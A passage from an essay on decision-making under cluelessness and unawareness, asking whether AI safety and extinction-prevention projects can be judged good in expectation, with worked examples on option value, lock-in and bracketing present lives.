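Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and one of Kollin's co-authors, questions this approach. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, he writes that even if a project avoids the listed harms, people should ask whether they have considered harms and benefits that nobody has discovered yet. He doubts that anyone can weigh all these effects precisely enough to say, without making an arbitrary choice, whether a project aimed at existential risk from AI is good in expectation.

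The researcher has made every estimate *on her list* positive. Suppose there is a long-run effect she hasn't thought of, which could be worth anything from −2 to +2. The value of the redesigned standard then ranges from −0.8 to +3.7, so its sign is unclear again. Further redesign can't fix this, because she doesn't know what to change.

DiGiovanni has developed the point in a series of essays on unawareness, which led to a competition for critiques. One entry, *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, uses "total expected value" to mean the expected value of a choice, counting all its consequences everywhere. Impartial altruists seem to need some way to estimate this, but a list of known consequences covers only part of it.

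If she knew nothing about the unknown effects, she could reasonably assume that they are as likely to be good as bad and give them an expected value of zero. But she knows something about how such discoveries have gone in the past. Karnofsky, for example, expects the odds that safety work does good to move closer to even as people discover more considerations. That gives her a reason to lower her estimate, but not to abandon it.

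As Lewis points out, forecasters always overlook some considerations, sometimes important ones, yet their estimates still beat chance. Overlooked effects are a reason to be less confident in a careful estimate, but they would make it worthless only if they were usually large enough to outweigh the known effects. They don't seem to be that large over a few years, but nobody knows whether they are over thousands of years.

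Measurement also covers some effects that the researcher hasn't thought of. If she compares accident rates at laboratories with and without the standard, the result will include the effects of office politics, tired managers and anything else that affected accidents. DiGiovanni's objection therefore may not apply to her figure of +6, although it does apply to her figure of +1.2.

### Keeping options open

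People who don't know which action is best often advise waiting. A donor can save her money until better evidence arrives, and a government can acquire the power to regulate AI without using it yet. If the same person makes the later decision, with the same aims and more knowledge, an extra option can make her worse off only through what she gives up to keep it.

Karnofsky objects to this advice because, in policy, somebody else usually makes the later decision. Suppose the standard allows a regulator to demand a laboratory's confidential reports. This power would do 3 units of good under a responsible government, but 4 units of harm under one that used the reports to punish companies it disliked. Creating the power is good in expectation only if the chance of a responsible government is above 57 per cent. If the researcher's credence in a responsible government ranges from 40 to 70 per cent,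 she is as clueless about preserving this option as she was about the standard.

Saving money for the future has the same weakness over long periods. A donor who waits two years will probably still have the same aims. If she leaves a fund for people to spend two centuries from now, they will know more but may have different values, and a larger fund would increase the effects of their mistakes as well as their successes.

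It is also possible to wait too long. If the chance of lock-in is 5 per cent a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that it happens within ten years, and an option that nobody has used before lock-in may be worthless afterwards.

The advice works best when the option takes little money or effort, she keeps control of it and she will learn something soon. She could give the laboratory a two-year licence to use the standard and refuse to renew it if large firms were gaining too much. But this would control only the direct effects. If a rival had already copied the document, or a civil servant had put its definitions into a draft law, she couldn't withdraw those copies. A trial therefore preserves more of her options if the laboratory keeps the text confidential during the trial, though this would also delay any good from other laboratories copying it.

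### Whether preventing extinction avoids the problem

The case for a lasting effect is strongest for preventing extinction, and some people also think that this effect is obviously positive. Mogensen doubts that preventing extinction is an exception to his argument. He points out that there is little evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk from engineered pathogens or AI work, and he doubts that maximality would make such efforts obligatory.

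The sign is clear only if it is clear both that human survival is good in expectation and that the project lowers extinction risk. The researcher is clueless about survival itself if some of her admissible probability functions give the human future an expected value of +100 and others, which assign a high probability to vast numbers of suffering minds, give it −20. An asteroid-detection programme does well on the second condition, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and there are few obvious ways a telescope could make an impact more likely. AI safety research does worse on it, since the same work might stop a dangerous model or persuade a company to release one too early.

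Bracketing can remove the first difficulty. Extinction this century would kill about eight billion people who are already alive or soon will be, so the researcher could set aside everyone who might live later and still have a strong reason to prevent it. She would then have to compare reducing the risk of extinction with other ways of saving lives. A programme that cost $1 billion and cut the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. To match the bed nets, at about $4,500 per life, the programme would have to cut the risk by about 28 in a million.

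AI safety work still faces the second difficulty. If a researcher can't tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk of extinction, they also can't tell whether it is good for the eight billion people alive now. On Kollin's theory, the researcher would then have to set aside the project's effect on those people's survival too, and judge it by its other effects.
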